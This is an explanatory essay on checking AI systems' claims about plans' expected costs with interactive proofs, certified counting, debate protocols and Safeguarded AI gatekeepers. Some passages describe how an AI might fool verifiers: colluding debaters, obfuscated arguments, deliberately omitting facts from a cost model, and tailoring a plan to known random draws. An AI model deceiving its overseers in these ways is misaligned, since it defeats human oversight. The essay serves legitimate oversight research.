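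Some counts involve a choice the planner makes after learning the facts. For example, a sender may want the probability that at least one available detour would save the delivery. *Certifying Projected Knowledge Compilation* (Bryant, Tan and Heule, 2025) extends the certificates to such counts. D4 compiled 175 of 389 formulas from the 2024 competitions within 1,000 seconds each. A fast checker confirmed 172 of these compilations, and a formally verified checker confirmed 156.

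Better file formats alone won't make every count certifiable. *Proof Systems That Tightly Characterise Model Counting Algorithms* (Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche, 2026) shows that two other kinds of certificate are equivalent after moderate changes and closely match the reasoning of the best current counters. A formula that those counters can't solve is therefore unlikely to have a short certificate of either kind.

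### Approximate counts by random hashing

A prover who can find failing scenarios but can't count them can still prove that there are many. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser published a protocol for this in 1986. Suppose there are 100 risks at even odds, and the prover claims that at least 2^80 of the 2^100 scenarios fail, a failure probability of at least about one in a million.

1. The verifier picks a random rule that sorts all scenarios into 2^81 boxes. Each box has a number with 81 binary digits. For each digit, the verifier picks a random set of facts, and the digit records whether an odd or even number of them are true. One more coin toss decides whether to flip the digit.
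2. The verifier picks a random box.
3. The prover must name a failing scenario in that box. The verifier evaluates the formula to confirm that the scenario fails, and applies the rule to confirm that it belongs in the box.

If the claim is true, there are at least half as many failing scenarios as boxes. Some may share a box, but a random box still contains at least one with probability 3/8 or more. If only 2^79 scenarios fail, half the number claimed, at most a quarter of the boxes contain one. Over 600 repetitions, an honest prover can expect at least 225 successes, while a prover who overstates the number by a factor of two can expect at most 150. With a pass mark of 188, the probability of rejecting a true claim and the probability of accepting the overstated one are each below 1%.

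Like sum-check, the protocol is public-coin. *Lecture 20* (2025), from a course at the University of Illinois Chicago, explains that it works for any set whose members the prover can certify individually. The prover only has to solve NP search problems rather than counting problems in #P. SAT solvers often solve such search problems in practice, although the worst cases are hard.

The prover can improve on a factor of two by making a claim about lists of scenarios. If N scenarios fail, there are N^70 lists of 70 failing scenarios. Proving the number of lists to within a factor of two gives N to within a factor of 2^(1/70), or about 1%.

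The protocol can prove only that a number is large. This suits a critic who claims that a plan is riskier than its author admits, because the critic can search for rare failures that sampling would miss. It is less useful to the plan's author, who wants to show that failures are few. The author could prove that harmless scenarios are numerous, but if the failure probability is one in a million, a 1% error in that count would be far larger than the number of failures.

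Putting an upper limit on a count requires proving that a box contains no solutions beyond those already found. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for ApproxMC, a program that also sorts solutions into random boxes. ApproxMC makes the boxes small enough to list every solution in one of them, then multiplies the number of solutions in that box by the number of boxes. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The certificate lists the solutions, and a separate proof shows that the box contains no others.

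A one-time Isabelle proof establishes the method's accuracy. With the usual settings, the answer is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. For the delivery's count of 224, that means an answer from 125 to 403. The random bits must come from a source that the verifier trusts, because otherwise a rigged program could try different bits until it got a particular estimate.

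Of 1,896 test formulas, the certifying version of ApproxMC handled 1,202, and the checker confirmed 1,018 of these, or 84.7%. The other 184 checks exceeded the limit of 5,000 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory. On average, a successful check took 4.6 times as long as the count. While building the checker, Tan and colleagues found that ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased and that some random seeds caused an infinite loop. They fixed both faults.

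Hashing handles rare losses much better than sampling because its error is relative to the count, not to the range of possible costs. If a model's expected cost of 1,000 euros comes entirely from the one-in-a-million loss, a tolerance of 10% puts the estimate between 909 and 1,100 euros. ApproxMC needs boxes with up to about 1,300 solutions for this, however rare the loss is. But it only works if the cost model can be written as a formula and the search for solutions in each box succeeds.

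### Proofs about every input of a neural network

The accuracy of a neural network over all possible inputs is also an average. Testing the network on 26,500 random inputs gives its accuracy to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. Establishing the accuracy with certainty takes much more computation. If a network has to find the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, the simplest proof runs it on all 16.8 million inputs. With 20 numbers, there are 2^120 inputs.

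In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs by first working out how the network computes its answers. Suppose the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can then compare the attention for each pair of values and check the copying for each value. There are only 4,096 pairs, however many numbers the input contains. The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, and anyone can recheck it without a prover.

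Their experiments used small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest of several numbers. A better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs. The gap between the proven minimum accuracy and the actual accuracy also showed how well an explanation fitted the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a general test of explanations and lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

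Small errors are the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the remaining differences have no pattern that a short proof could use. The proof must use the worst case for each difference, so the errors add up and the guaranteed accuracy falls. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with an estimate of typical behavior, but this would lose the certainty of a proof.

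## What if the cost depends on human judgement or another black box?

At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates the cost polynomial at a random point, which requires a cost model that the verifier can read. Some costs have no such model, for example when a human assessor decides, scenario by scenario, whether a delivery has failed. Theorists would call the assessor an oracle, a function that anyone can query but whose inner workings nobody can see. A database run by someone else is also an oracle in this sense. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function, so its answer to a query never depends on earlier queries. An assessor who gets tired or a database that changes every hour fits this definition only roughly.

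If the judgement comes down to a few questions, the assessor can answer them beforehand and the parties can write the answers into the cost formula. For example, the assessor might set one price each for a late, a damaged and a lost delivery. This becomes difficult when every scenario raises its own question.

### Where the exchange breaks

In the delivery example, the verifier needed the value of g at (10, 3, 7). An assessor can judge a delivery with a storm and an open bridge, but not one where the storm variable is 10.

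The multilinear extension of the assessor's answers has a value at that point. If the assessor agrees with the formula, the value is 65 modulo 101, the weighted sum calculated earlier from the table. But to compute it without help, the verifier must ask the assessor about all eight scenarios, and could then count the failures directly. Having the prover commit to a list of answers doesn't help, because those answers may not be the assessor's.

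For an exact total, no other protocol with a single prover can avoid this problem. Suppose the assessor fails five of the eight scenarios, and an honest prover can always convince the verifier of that. With a second assessor who disagrees with the first about one scenario, the true total is four or six, but a dishonest prover can send the same messages and still claim five. The verifier can detect this only by asking about that scenario.

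If a verifier asks q questions about 2^n scenarios, there is at least one scenario that it asks about with probability at most q/2^n. If the assessors differ there, the false total passes with probability at least 1 − q/2^n, however long the conversation and however fast the computers. To bring that probability down to 1/3, the verifier has to ask about two thirds of all scenarios, which means six of the eight for the delivery. With 100 facts and a million questions, its chance of noticing the difference is less than one in 10^24.

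Polynomials avoid this problem when the verifier can evaluate them, because a change in one scenario changes the polynomial's value at almost every point of the field. If the assessor also failed the delivery when only the driver is sick, the value at (10, 3, 7) would go from 65 to 90. Evaluating the polynomial at one random point would very probably reveal the change, but the assessor can't provide that value.

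### Results that do not relativise

A theorem about proof systems relativises if it remains true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The theorem that every counting claim has an interactive proof doesn't relativise, as the two assessors show. Even the simpler claim "the assessor fails no scenario" has no interactive proof when the assessor is a black box. The prover can prove the opposite claim by naming a failing scenario, which the verifier then asks the assessor about. But a dishonest prover won't reveal a failure, and the verifier has almost no chance of finding a single one among 2^100 scenarios by asking at random.

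Claims of this kind belong to co-NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short witness. In 1988, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some co-NP questions have no interactive proof. About a year later, Lund and colleagues found interactive proofs for all of co-NP in the ordinary setting without an oracle. The two results are compatible because arithmetization works on a formula, which an oracle doesn't have.

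The failure also occurs with random oracles, not only specially built ones. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, considered an oracle whose answer to each question is fixed by a coin toss. With probability one, some co-NP problems have no interactive proof relative to such an oracle, so IP no longer equals PSPACE. Together with Shamir's theorem, this result refutes Charles Bennett and John Gill's hypothesis that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one.

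Assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't solve the problem. Guan and colleagues note that arbitrary computations with an oracle can't be verified efficiently, even if the verification only has to withstand efficient cheaters. But they cite a result by Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson that IP = PSPACE still holds if the verifier can also query a low-degree extension of the oracle, which is what the last check lacks.

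### Irving's heuristic

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has drawn a practical rule from these theorems: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize" (quoted in Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). When people supervise an AI system, their judgement is part of the verification. We can ask a person questions, but we can't write their judgement as a circuit or evaluate it at a field element.

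Irving offers this as a heuristic and allows for exceptions. If a program can replace the human verifier, as with models trained to prove their own answers, other techniques become available. Someone may also find an unforeseen use for a result that doesn't relativise, which Irving would welcome because such results often rest on stronger methods.

He also regards relativising as necessary but not sufficient. Giving everyone an oracle models the limits of human judgement but not the limits of the machine's judgement. An AI system may be unable to explain or defend a conclusion it reached by intuition.

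The heuristic applies to the part of the cost that depends on people. It isn't a reason to avoid sum-check when the cost model is a formula or a program, since the verifier can read those.

### Debate between two provers

In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. In the check by halves, a verifier who chooses halves at random almost always misses the error. A second prover who knows the true subtotals can fix this by pointing to the false half. Suppose Anna claims that the assessor fails six scenarios, and Ben claims that it fails five.

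1. Anna splits her 6 into 2 scenarios without a storm and 4 with one. Ben disputes the 4.
2. Anna splits the 4 into 2 with the bridge open and 2 with it closed. Ben disputes the first 2.
3. Anna splits that 2 into 1 with a healthy driver and 1 with a sick driver. Ben disputes the case with the healthy driver.
4. The verifier asks the assessor whether the delivery fails when there is a storm, the bridge is open and the driver is healthy. The assessor says no, so Anna loses.

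With 100 facts, the debate takes 100 steps but needs only one question to the assessor. If Anna's total is right, she can split it truthfully each time, and any objection leads to a scenario in which the assessor confirms her figure. The method uses no polynomials or field elements, so it works with any oracle. The counting argument doesn't apply, because if Anna's total is wrong, an honest opponent leads the verifier to a scenario where her figure is wrong.

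Debate can settle every question in PSPACE, and this result relativises, meaning that it still holds when the computation and the judge can query the same black box. A quantified formula already describes a game in which one player chooses the variables after "there is" and the other chooses those after "for all". If the claim is that no plan costs less than 2,100 euros, the opponent names a plan that it says costs less, and the two then narrow their dispute over its total by repeatedly splitting the sum in half.

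All this depends on one of the two provers arguing for the truth. If both share a mistake, or do better by cooperating, neither objects to the false half, so the verifier never checks it. Chen and colleagues add that both AI systems need the right incentives and equal abilities. According to the 2018 proposal itself, honesty wins only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The objector also has to find the error. In the debate about the delivery, Ben must know the true subtotals, and with 100 risks that can require solving #P problems. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates whose honest participants need only polynomial time. But a dishonest debater may still build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

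### One prover and a robust computation

Chen and colleagues do without the second prover by checking only computations they call ε-robust. The output of such a computation stays the same whichever of the oracle's answers are wrong, as long as the wrong answers make up no more than a fraction ε of the total. A prover must therefore falsify more than that fraction to make a false output look right, and random checks will probably find at least one of the false answers.

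In the version with the fewest steps, the prover runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to the list with a hash. It then proves that a list with this hash leads to the claimed output, using a short cryptographic argument that Joe Kilian devised in 1992. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries, has the prover reveal them, and checks the answers by asking the oracle the same questions. With ε = 0.1, the verifier checks 20 entries, and a list with more than 10% false answers passes every check with probability below 0.9^20, or about 12%. Repetition lowers this further.

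Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power. In these, the prover reveals the entries the verifier requests instead of committing to the list with a hash, and the verifier needs a proof that these questions really arise in the computation. The layered protocol for circuits supplies this proof if the questions are independent. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends checksums that fix the list level by level. With d levels, the number of questions grows from about 1/ε to about d/ε.

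These protocols spare the human judge most of the questions, but they don't always save the verifier computing time. For a circuit with D layers and ℓ questions to the oracle, the verifier's running time includes a term proportional to εℓD. If ε is 0.1, εℓD is a tenth of the number of questions multiplied by the number of layers, so the verifier still does a lot of arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people are involved, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with a single judgement doesn't mean much. If a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

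Redundancy doesn't always help, and the paper's opening example shows why. An AI system has written a long contract, and a person must confirm that every passage is correct. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and one of them is wrong. A prover has to falsify only one answer out of 1,000 to make the contract look correct. If five people judge each passage and all agree, the prover has to falsify three answers out of 5,000. The computation is robust to two wrong answers, so ε is 0.0004. With 2/ε checks, the verifier would have to ask for 5,000 judgements, as many as there are. By contrast, the claim "at least 95% of the passages are correct" is much easier to check if the true share is 99%.

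### When the oracle is a polynomial

If the oracle can answer at field elements and its answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the computation doesn't have to be robust, and the verifier in Chen and colleagues' protocol needs to query the oracle only once. Suppose an oracle returns the square of any number modulo 101. The verifier knows only that the answers follow a polynomial of degree at most 2. A computation queries the oracle at 2 and then at 5, and the prover falsely reports the answers as 4 and 26.

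The prover must commit to two polynomials. The first, G(z) = 3z − 1, gives the questions, which are 2 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. The second gives the answers and should be F(z) = (3z − 1)². To cover up the lie, the prover uses 9z² − 5z instead, which is 4 at z = 1 and 26 at z = 2. The verifier picks a random point, say z = 10, where the prover's polynomials give the question 29 and the answer 42. The oracle answers 33 to question 29, so the verifier rejects. The verifier would have missed the lie only if it had picked z = 1.

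If the field is large, the same single question is enough to check a computation that consults the oracle a million times. The protocol's commitments rely on the difficulty of finding short solutions to systems of equations, not on elliptic curves, so recent doubts about those curves don't affect it.

Any database has a low-degree extension, so whoever runs a database could offer this service by computing a weighted sum of all its entries for each request. The verifier would have to trust that party to calculate correctly. A human judge can't offer it directly. But if we knew that a judge's losses were sums of contributions from single facts and pairs of facts, the answers for 5,051 scenarios would determine the losses for all 2^100 scenarios with 100 facts, and also the extension's value at any point over the field. Chen and colleagues suggest further work on oracles that a simple model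 can learn. People's judgements may not have such a simple structure, and a proof that assumes it doesn't apply when the assumption is false.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues return to robust computations and replace the hash commitment with rewinding, in which the verifier restores the prover's saved state before each question. Their protocol has three parts:

1. The prover runs the computation, records all the oracle's answers and the value of every gate, and encodes the record with an error-correcting code.
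2. The prover shows that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. The oracle's answers now count as ordinary inputs, so existing proof systems for circuits can do this.
3. The verifier picks random questions from the record and compares the recorded answers with the oracle's own. To read these entries reliably, the two parties run sum-check on a random combination of them.

The protocol needs no cryptography, and it is sound against any prover, however powerful, that the verifier can really reset. After reading the circuit once, the verifier runs in time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, so the εℓD term disappears. The honest prover runs in time proportional to the size of the computation.

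A verifier that can rewind a prover has much the same power as one that can question several provers who can't talk to each other. *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) answers an old question of Fortnow's by constructing an oracle relative to which such provers can establish claims that no single ordinary prover can. The claims concern problems that quantum computers can solve quickly. Rewinding must therefore also add power relative to this oracle. The verifier still can't certify an exact total with few questions, because a prover can give the first assessor's replies after every rewind.

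Guan and colleagues tested the protocol in the image-classifier experiment mentioned earlier, with the classifier as the judge. Each view contained only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier recognized the digit in 59.4% of random views. The verifier checked majority votes over 2^8 to 2^26 (67 million) views, with a soundness error of at most 2^−40. It queried the classifier a median of about 76 times, and only 80 times with 67 million views.

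The number of questions barely grew because the median robustness ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. With ε = 0.31, a false output passes 77 random checks with probability below 2^−41, regardless of the number of views. Checking took less computing time than direct evaluation only above about seven million views, but the number of questions matters more when the judge is slow. If a person took ten seconds per judgement, 67 million judgements would take 21 years without a break, while 80 would take about 13 minutes.

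The prover, however, needs all 67 million answers. If the judge is a person, the prover has to predict most of them. Because the protocol rejects at the first mismatch, a prover whose predictions are wrong 2% of the time would pass 80 checks only about 20% of the time, even though its output is correct. If the verifier instead allowed up to five mismatches, this prover would pass more than 99% of the time. A prover with a false output would need more than 31% of its answers to be wrong, so it would still pass less than once in ten million attempts.

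Guan and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They used only images whose smallest circuit had an ε of at least 1/8, so the results don't show how often ordinary tasks are robust. They also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, although a large model's state takes time to copy.

### Averages of judgements

Suppose a plan depends on a million yes-or-no judgements, and 70% of them are "yes". The exact mean isn't robust, since one changed answer moves it by a millionth, but the claim "the mean exceeds 0.6" stays true until 100,000 answers change from "yes" to "no".

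But this robustness depends on the true answers, which the verifier doesn't know. If the true mean were exactly 0.6, a single false "yes" would make the claim look true. To avoid this problem, the verifier can have the prover fix a complete list of answers and prove, with sum-check, that the list's mean is 0.7. If the true mean is 0.6 or less, at least 10% of the list must be wrong. Such a list passes 44 random checks with probability below 1%.

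Sampling can check the same claim without a prover. By Hoeffding's bound, 922 randomly sampled judgements are enough to distinguish a mean of 0.7 from one of 0.6, with at most a 1% chance of error in either direction. The table compares the two methods for other means, each against a threshold of 0.6.

| Mean | Questions by sampling alone | Questions when checking a prover's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 231 | 21 |
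| 0.7 | 922 | 44 |
| 0.61 | 92,104 | 459 |

The prover's list saves more questions as the margin narrows, because halving the margin roughly doubles the number of checks but quadruples the sample needed. When the margin is comfortable, though, collecting a few hundred judgements is practical, and sampling doesn't require anyone to know the other answers. Guan and colleagues concede that in their own experiment the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views.

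Their protocol is more useful when a long computation lies between the judgements and the final result. Suppose a program uses ten million judgements about road conditions to estimate delays, plans routes for a whole fleet, and recommends one of two sites for a depot. The verifier can use a sample to estimate the average judgement, but not to determine which site the program would choose. If changing any 5% of the judgements would leave the recommendation the same, 555 random checks bring the chance of missing a false recommendation below 2^−41, and the rest of the proof verifies the route and delay calculations. Later questions may also depend on earlier answers, and a plain sample can't reproduce that dependence.

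Someone still has to establish the 5%. This is simple for a majority vote, because it depends only on how many votes separate the two sides. For a route planner, it means finding the most damaging way to change half a million judgements, which may be harder than running the program. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough. They also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to run it, and they leave open how to check a task that nobody knows how to describe.

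## Which AI claims about plans could be checked this way?

An AI system that proposes a plan may attach a number to it, such as an expected cost of 2,240 euros. Sum-check can test that number if three conditions hold:

1. Someone has written down the cost function and the probabilities, and the verifier accepted them before the exchange.
2. Some prover can compute the round polynomials, most of which are sums over a huge number of scenarios.
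3. The verifier can afford the last step, which is to evaluate the cost polynomial at one random point.

The first condition already rules out many claims about plans.

| Claim | Accepted model | Prover can compute the sums | Verifier can afford the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an inventory plan over a million listed demand scenarios | yes | yes | yes |
| Failure risk of a network with 60 parts and a simple structure | yes | yes | yes |
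| Cost of a logistics plan, according to a neural simulator with 200 random bits | yes, with agreed rounding | no | yes, with the layered protocol |
| Expected effect of a foreign policy | no | there is no agreed sum | there is nothing to evaluate |

### Two plans that pass

Suppose a shop reorders whenever its stock falls below 40, and a file lists a million possible years of daily demand with their probabilities. The file and the costs of storage and lost sales make up the whole model. The sum-check protocol could be used to check the rule's average cost, since the prover has only a million rows to process and the verifier can read the file once or rely on a commitment to it. But the verifier may as well recompute the average, because applying the rule to every listed year takes only 365 million daily steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. A prover is more useful if the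 file is secret, or if each scenario takes a minute to simulate, in which case a million scenarios would take almost two years.

A network with 60 parts has 2^60 scenarios, over a billion billion. If its treewidth is 10, one sum takes about 60 × 2^11 steps, or 120,000. With degree 3 in every variable, the prover needs 240 such sums, which take well under a second. Here too, the prover can instead send a good order for processing the parts, and the verifier can then do a single sum alone. A bad order would make the calculation slower but not wrong.

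Sum-check is worth using on networks with higher treewidth. At treewidth 34, computing one sum takes about two trillion steps and needs a table of 550 gigabytes. A company with a data center can compute 240 of these sums, and a phone can still check the result.

### A simulator that nobody can sum over

Suppose the simulator for a logistics plan is a neural network that reads 200 random bits. Its weights are a written model, but nobody can read them like a formula, so the verifier has to judge the simulator by its past predictions. The obstacle is that the prover has to add up the network's outputs over all of the roughly 1.6 × 10^60 strings of 200 bits, and nobody knows a shortcut for doing this with a typical neural network.

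An approximate check is still possible. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study protocols that accept claims close to the truth and reject claims far from it. Suppose the AI claims that the plan misses its deadline in 10% of cases, and the verifier wants to catch errors of more than two percentage points. The simplest protocol has three steps:

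1. The verifier draws two random 200-bit numbers, from which both parties calculate the same million random strings.
2. The prover runs the simulator on all of them and sends the results, one bit each. The verifier checks that between 9.5% and 10.5% of the results are missed deadlines.
3. The verifier picks 459 strings at random, runs the simulator on them and compares the results with the prover's.

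With probability at least 99%, the true rate among the million strings is within half a point of the simulator's overall rate. In that case, if the claim is off by more than two points, at least 1% of the prover's list must be wrong, and the probability that 459 checks find no errors is below 1%. A verifier working alone would need about 26,500 runs for a similar guarantee. Couteau and colleagues also give a longer exchange that avoids sending the full list of results.

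The plan must be final before the verifier draws the strings, because an AI that knew them could tailor the plan to them. If several auditors want to share one draw, they can take the random numbers from a public lottery. The savings are smaller when the cases come from the real world instead of a simulator, because the verifier must still collect as many cases as ordinary sampling requires, even though it needs to evaluate only a small share of them.

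### A policy without an agreed model

The claim that a package of sanctions will shorten a war by three months on average can't be checked this way. There is no agreed list of the relevant facts or their probabilities, so there is no sum to check, and a faster computer or a better protocol wouldn't help. Asking experts to judge each scenario would make the outcome a black box, with the limits that brings. A ministry could write its own model and prove the model's expected value, but people who disagree about sanctions would mostly disagree about the model.

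### The planner and the prover

Once a plan is in a file, an ordinary solver can calculate its expected cost and act as the prover, so the AI that proposed the plan doesn't have to prove anything about it. The solver blic already works this way for logical formulas. *iSMC* (2026) presents a similar program for model checking, which tests whether a system can ever behave in a forbidden way. The program uses decision diagrams and certifies its answers interactively.

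With such a solver, the AI's own estimate is only a guess to compare with the proved figure, which doesn't depend on the AI being honest or even switched on. A proof is useful even from one's own solver, because fast solvers are long programs that may contain bugs or run on rented machines, while the verifier's program is much shorter.

Some researchers instead train the AI to prove its own answers. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call such systems self-proving models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The work appeared at the NeurIPS 2025 conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. In their experiment, a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answer correct.

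The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the pair (−1, 3) is a proof because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers, and a false answer can't pass both checks.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
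| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of accepted proofs. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own proofs, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. Reinforcement learning was slower, taking four million iterations compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The best model learned from examples that also contained the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, which produces the proof. It could also prove answers for pairs of numbers that need more steps than the examples showed.

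Amit and colleagues note that each task currently requires its own trained model. Their proof is a single message of two numbers, but sum-check for 60 risks takes 60 rounds of exact arithmetic. A model that got each round right 99% of the time would get all 60 right only 55% of the time. For a plan's cost, it is simpler to let the model call a solver.

### A correct total over a wrong model

Sum-check does not test whether the model matches the world. Suppose a plant has 30 pumps, each with a spare, and stops if both pumps in any pair fail. If each pump fails independently with probability 1%, the plant stops with probability 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3%. But suppose there is also a 1% chance of a power cut that would disable both pumps in one pair. The true risk is then about 1.3%, more than four times as high. If the model leaves out the power cut, a prover can answer every question honestly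 and the verifier will still accept 0.3%.

An AI that writes the model can, by accident or on purpose, omit a fact, set a probability too low, cap the losses, or define failure so narrowly that scenarios with large losses count as successes. The protocol detects none of this, so it is safer if someone else writes the model.

Even then, an AI that searches many plans tends to find the ones whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans have the same true cost, and the model misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 100 euros. On average, the plan that looks cheapest will cost about 324 euros more than the model predicts, even though the proof of its modeled cost is valid.

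Uncertain probabilities are easier to handle than missing facts. If experts can say only that the probability of a storm is between 5% and 20%, the delivery's expected loss is between 2,120 and 2,480 euros, and the verifier can check both figures. When the risks are independent and each can only increase the loss, one run with every probability at its upper limit gives the highest possible expected loss. When some events raise the cost and others lower it depending on the circumstances, the worst case may be any of 2^100 combinations of upper and lower limits, and finding it is as hard as finding the best plan.

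### How would anyone justify a world model?

Proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They combine a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a proof that an AI system meets the specification in that model. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI, a programme of this kind.

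Dalrymple's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI agent act only within proven limits, such as a maximum probability of serious harm. Nobody has to trust the frontier AI model that writes the proof, because a formally verified checker tests each step. The world model can't be tested this way, so Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit it, which requires a modeling language that people can read and programs can reason about. The language would also have to express uncertainty that can't be reduced to a single probability. AI assistants would help write the models, supervised by experts on subjects such as power grids or epidemics.

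Dalrymple set out to answer three objections: that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world, that AI systems with proofs wouldn't be economically competitive, and that businesses would use ordinary AI anyway.

The pump example shows why the objection about specification is serious. An auditor can examine every line of a model but has no list of what the model leaves out. Auditing is more convincing for a power grid, where engineers have long records of what goes wrong, than for sanctions. The programme's current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, adds tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions, as well as monitors that compare new observations with the model while the system runs. A monitor could reveal that two pumps fail together more often than the model predicts, but only after those failures have happened.

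ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million, and moved the money to tools for modeling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without that work. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, his successor as programme director, wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely".

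The programme now starts with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million and describes a call for proposals, opened on 4 September 2026, for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks their systems. Ammann cites AI systems' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks, and an earlier US project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks, even on a manned helicopter. Starting with cybersecurity also makes the world model easier to justify, because much of what it must model is the software itself.

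The possible applications still include plans, such as those for managing inventory and routing transport. Ammann describes planning tools whose recommendations have "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". The programme is due to end in late 2027, and she leaves open how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity.

Such guarantees can be upper bounds instead of exact totals, which may need no sum over scenarios. Suppose each attempt to dig a moat takes an hour and succeeds with probability 1/2. To prove that the expected time is at most two hours, the prover assigns the number 2 to the state "no moat" and 0 to "moat". The checker confirms that 2 covers the next hour plus the average of the numbers for the states that may follow:

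1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 2.

This proves the bound even though the digging could take any number of attempts. Some certificates on Ammann's list are based on functions of this kind, which mathematicians call supermartingales. For a plan with many states, the checker needs a proof that the inequality holds in all of them. Such a proof may be possible even when nobody can compute the exact expected cost.

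### What the verifier learns about the plan

Someone deciding whether to approve a plan will also want to know what makes it expensive. Sum-check confirms the total for the model but doesn't show which scenarios contribute most. The round polynomials don't show this either, because after the first round they are sums with some variables fixed to random field elements, which don't correspond to real scenarios.

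Additional sums can recover part of the explanation. One example is the delivery's expected loss of 2,800 euros with a sick driver, and the two parties can repeat the calculation for every risk. They multiply the weighted polynomial by the risk's variable, which sets every scenario without that risk to zero, and run the protocol again to confirm the remaining total out of 1,000. The rest of the 224 comes from scenarios without the risk.

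| Risk | Total for scenarios with this risk | Expected loss if it happens (euros) | Expected loss if it doesn't (euros) | Effect of one more percentage point of probability (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 44 | 4,400 | 2,000 | +24 |
| Bridge closed | 200 | 10,000 | 300 | +97 |
| Driver sick | 84 | 2,800 | 2,000 | +8 |

The totals add up to more than 224 because some scenarios include several risks. The last column assumes the risks are independent. It also helps audit the model, because an error in the bridge's probability matters about 12 times as much as an equal error in the driver's. For 100 risks, the whole table takes 101 runs and about 800 kilobytes.

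Looking at one risk at a time can miss dangerous combinations, so the verifier can ask the prover to name non-overlapping groups of scenarios and prove each group's total. For the delivery, "bridge closed" accounts for 200, and "bridge open, storm and sick driver" accounts for the other 24. In a larger model, ten groups might account for 90% of the expected loss. The verifier then knows that the remaining scenarios contribute exactly 10%.

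A prover can still give a useless explanation, such as the single group "something goes wrong", which covers the whole loss. To rule this out, the verifier can also ask for the probability of each group, which is another sum the protocol can check. If a group has a probability of 1% but accounts for 80% of the expected loss, the planner knows to examine it.
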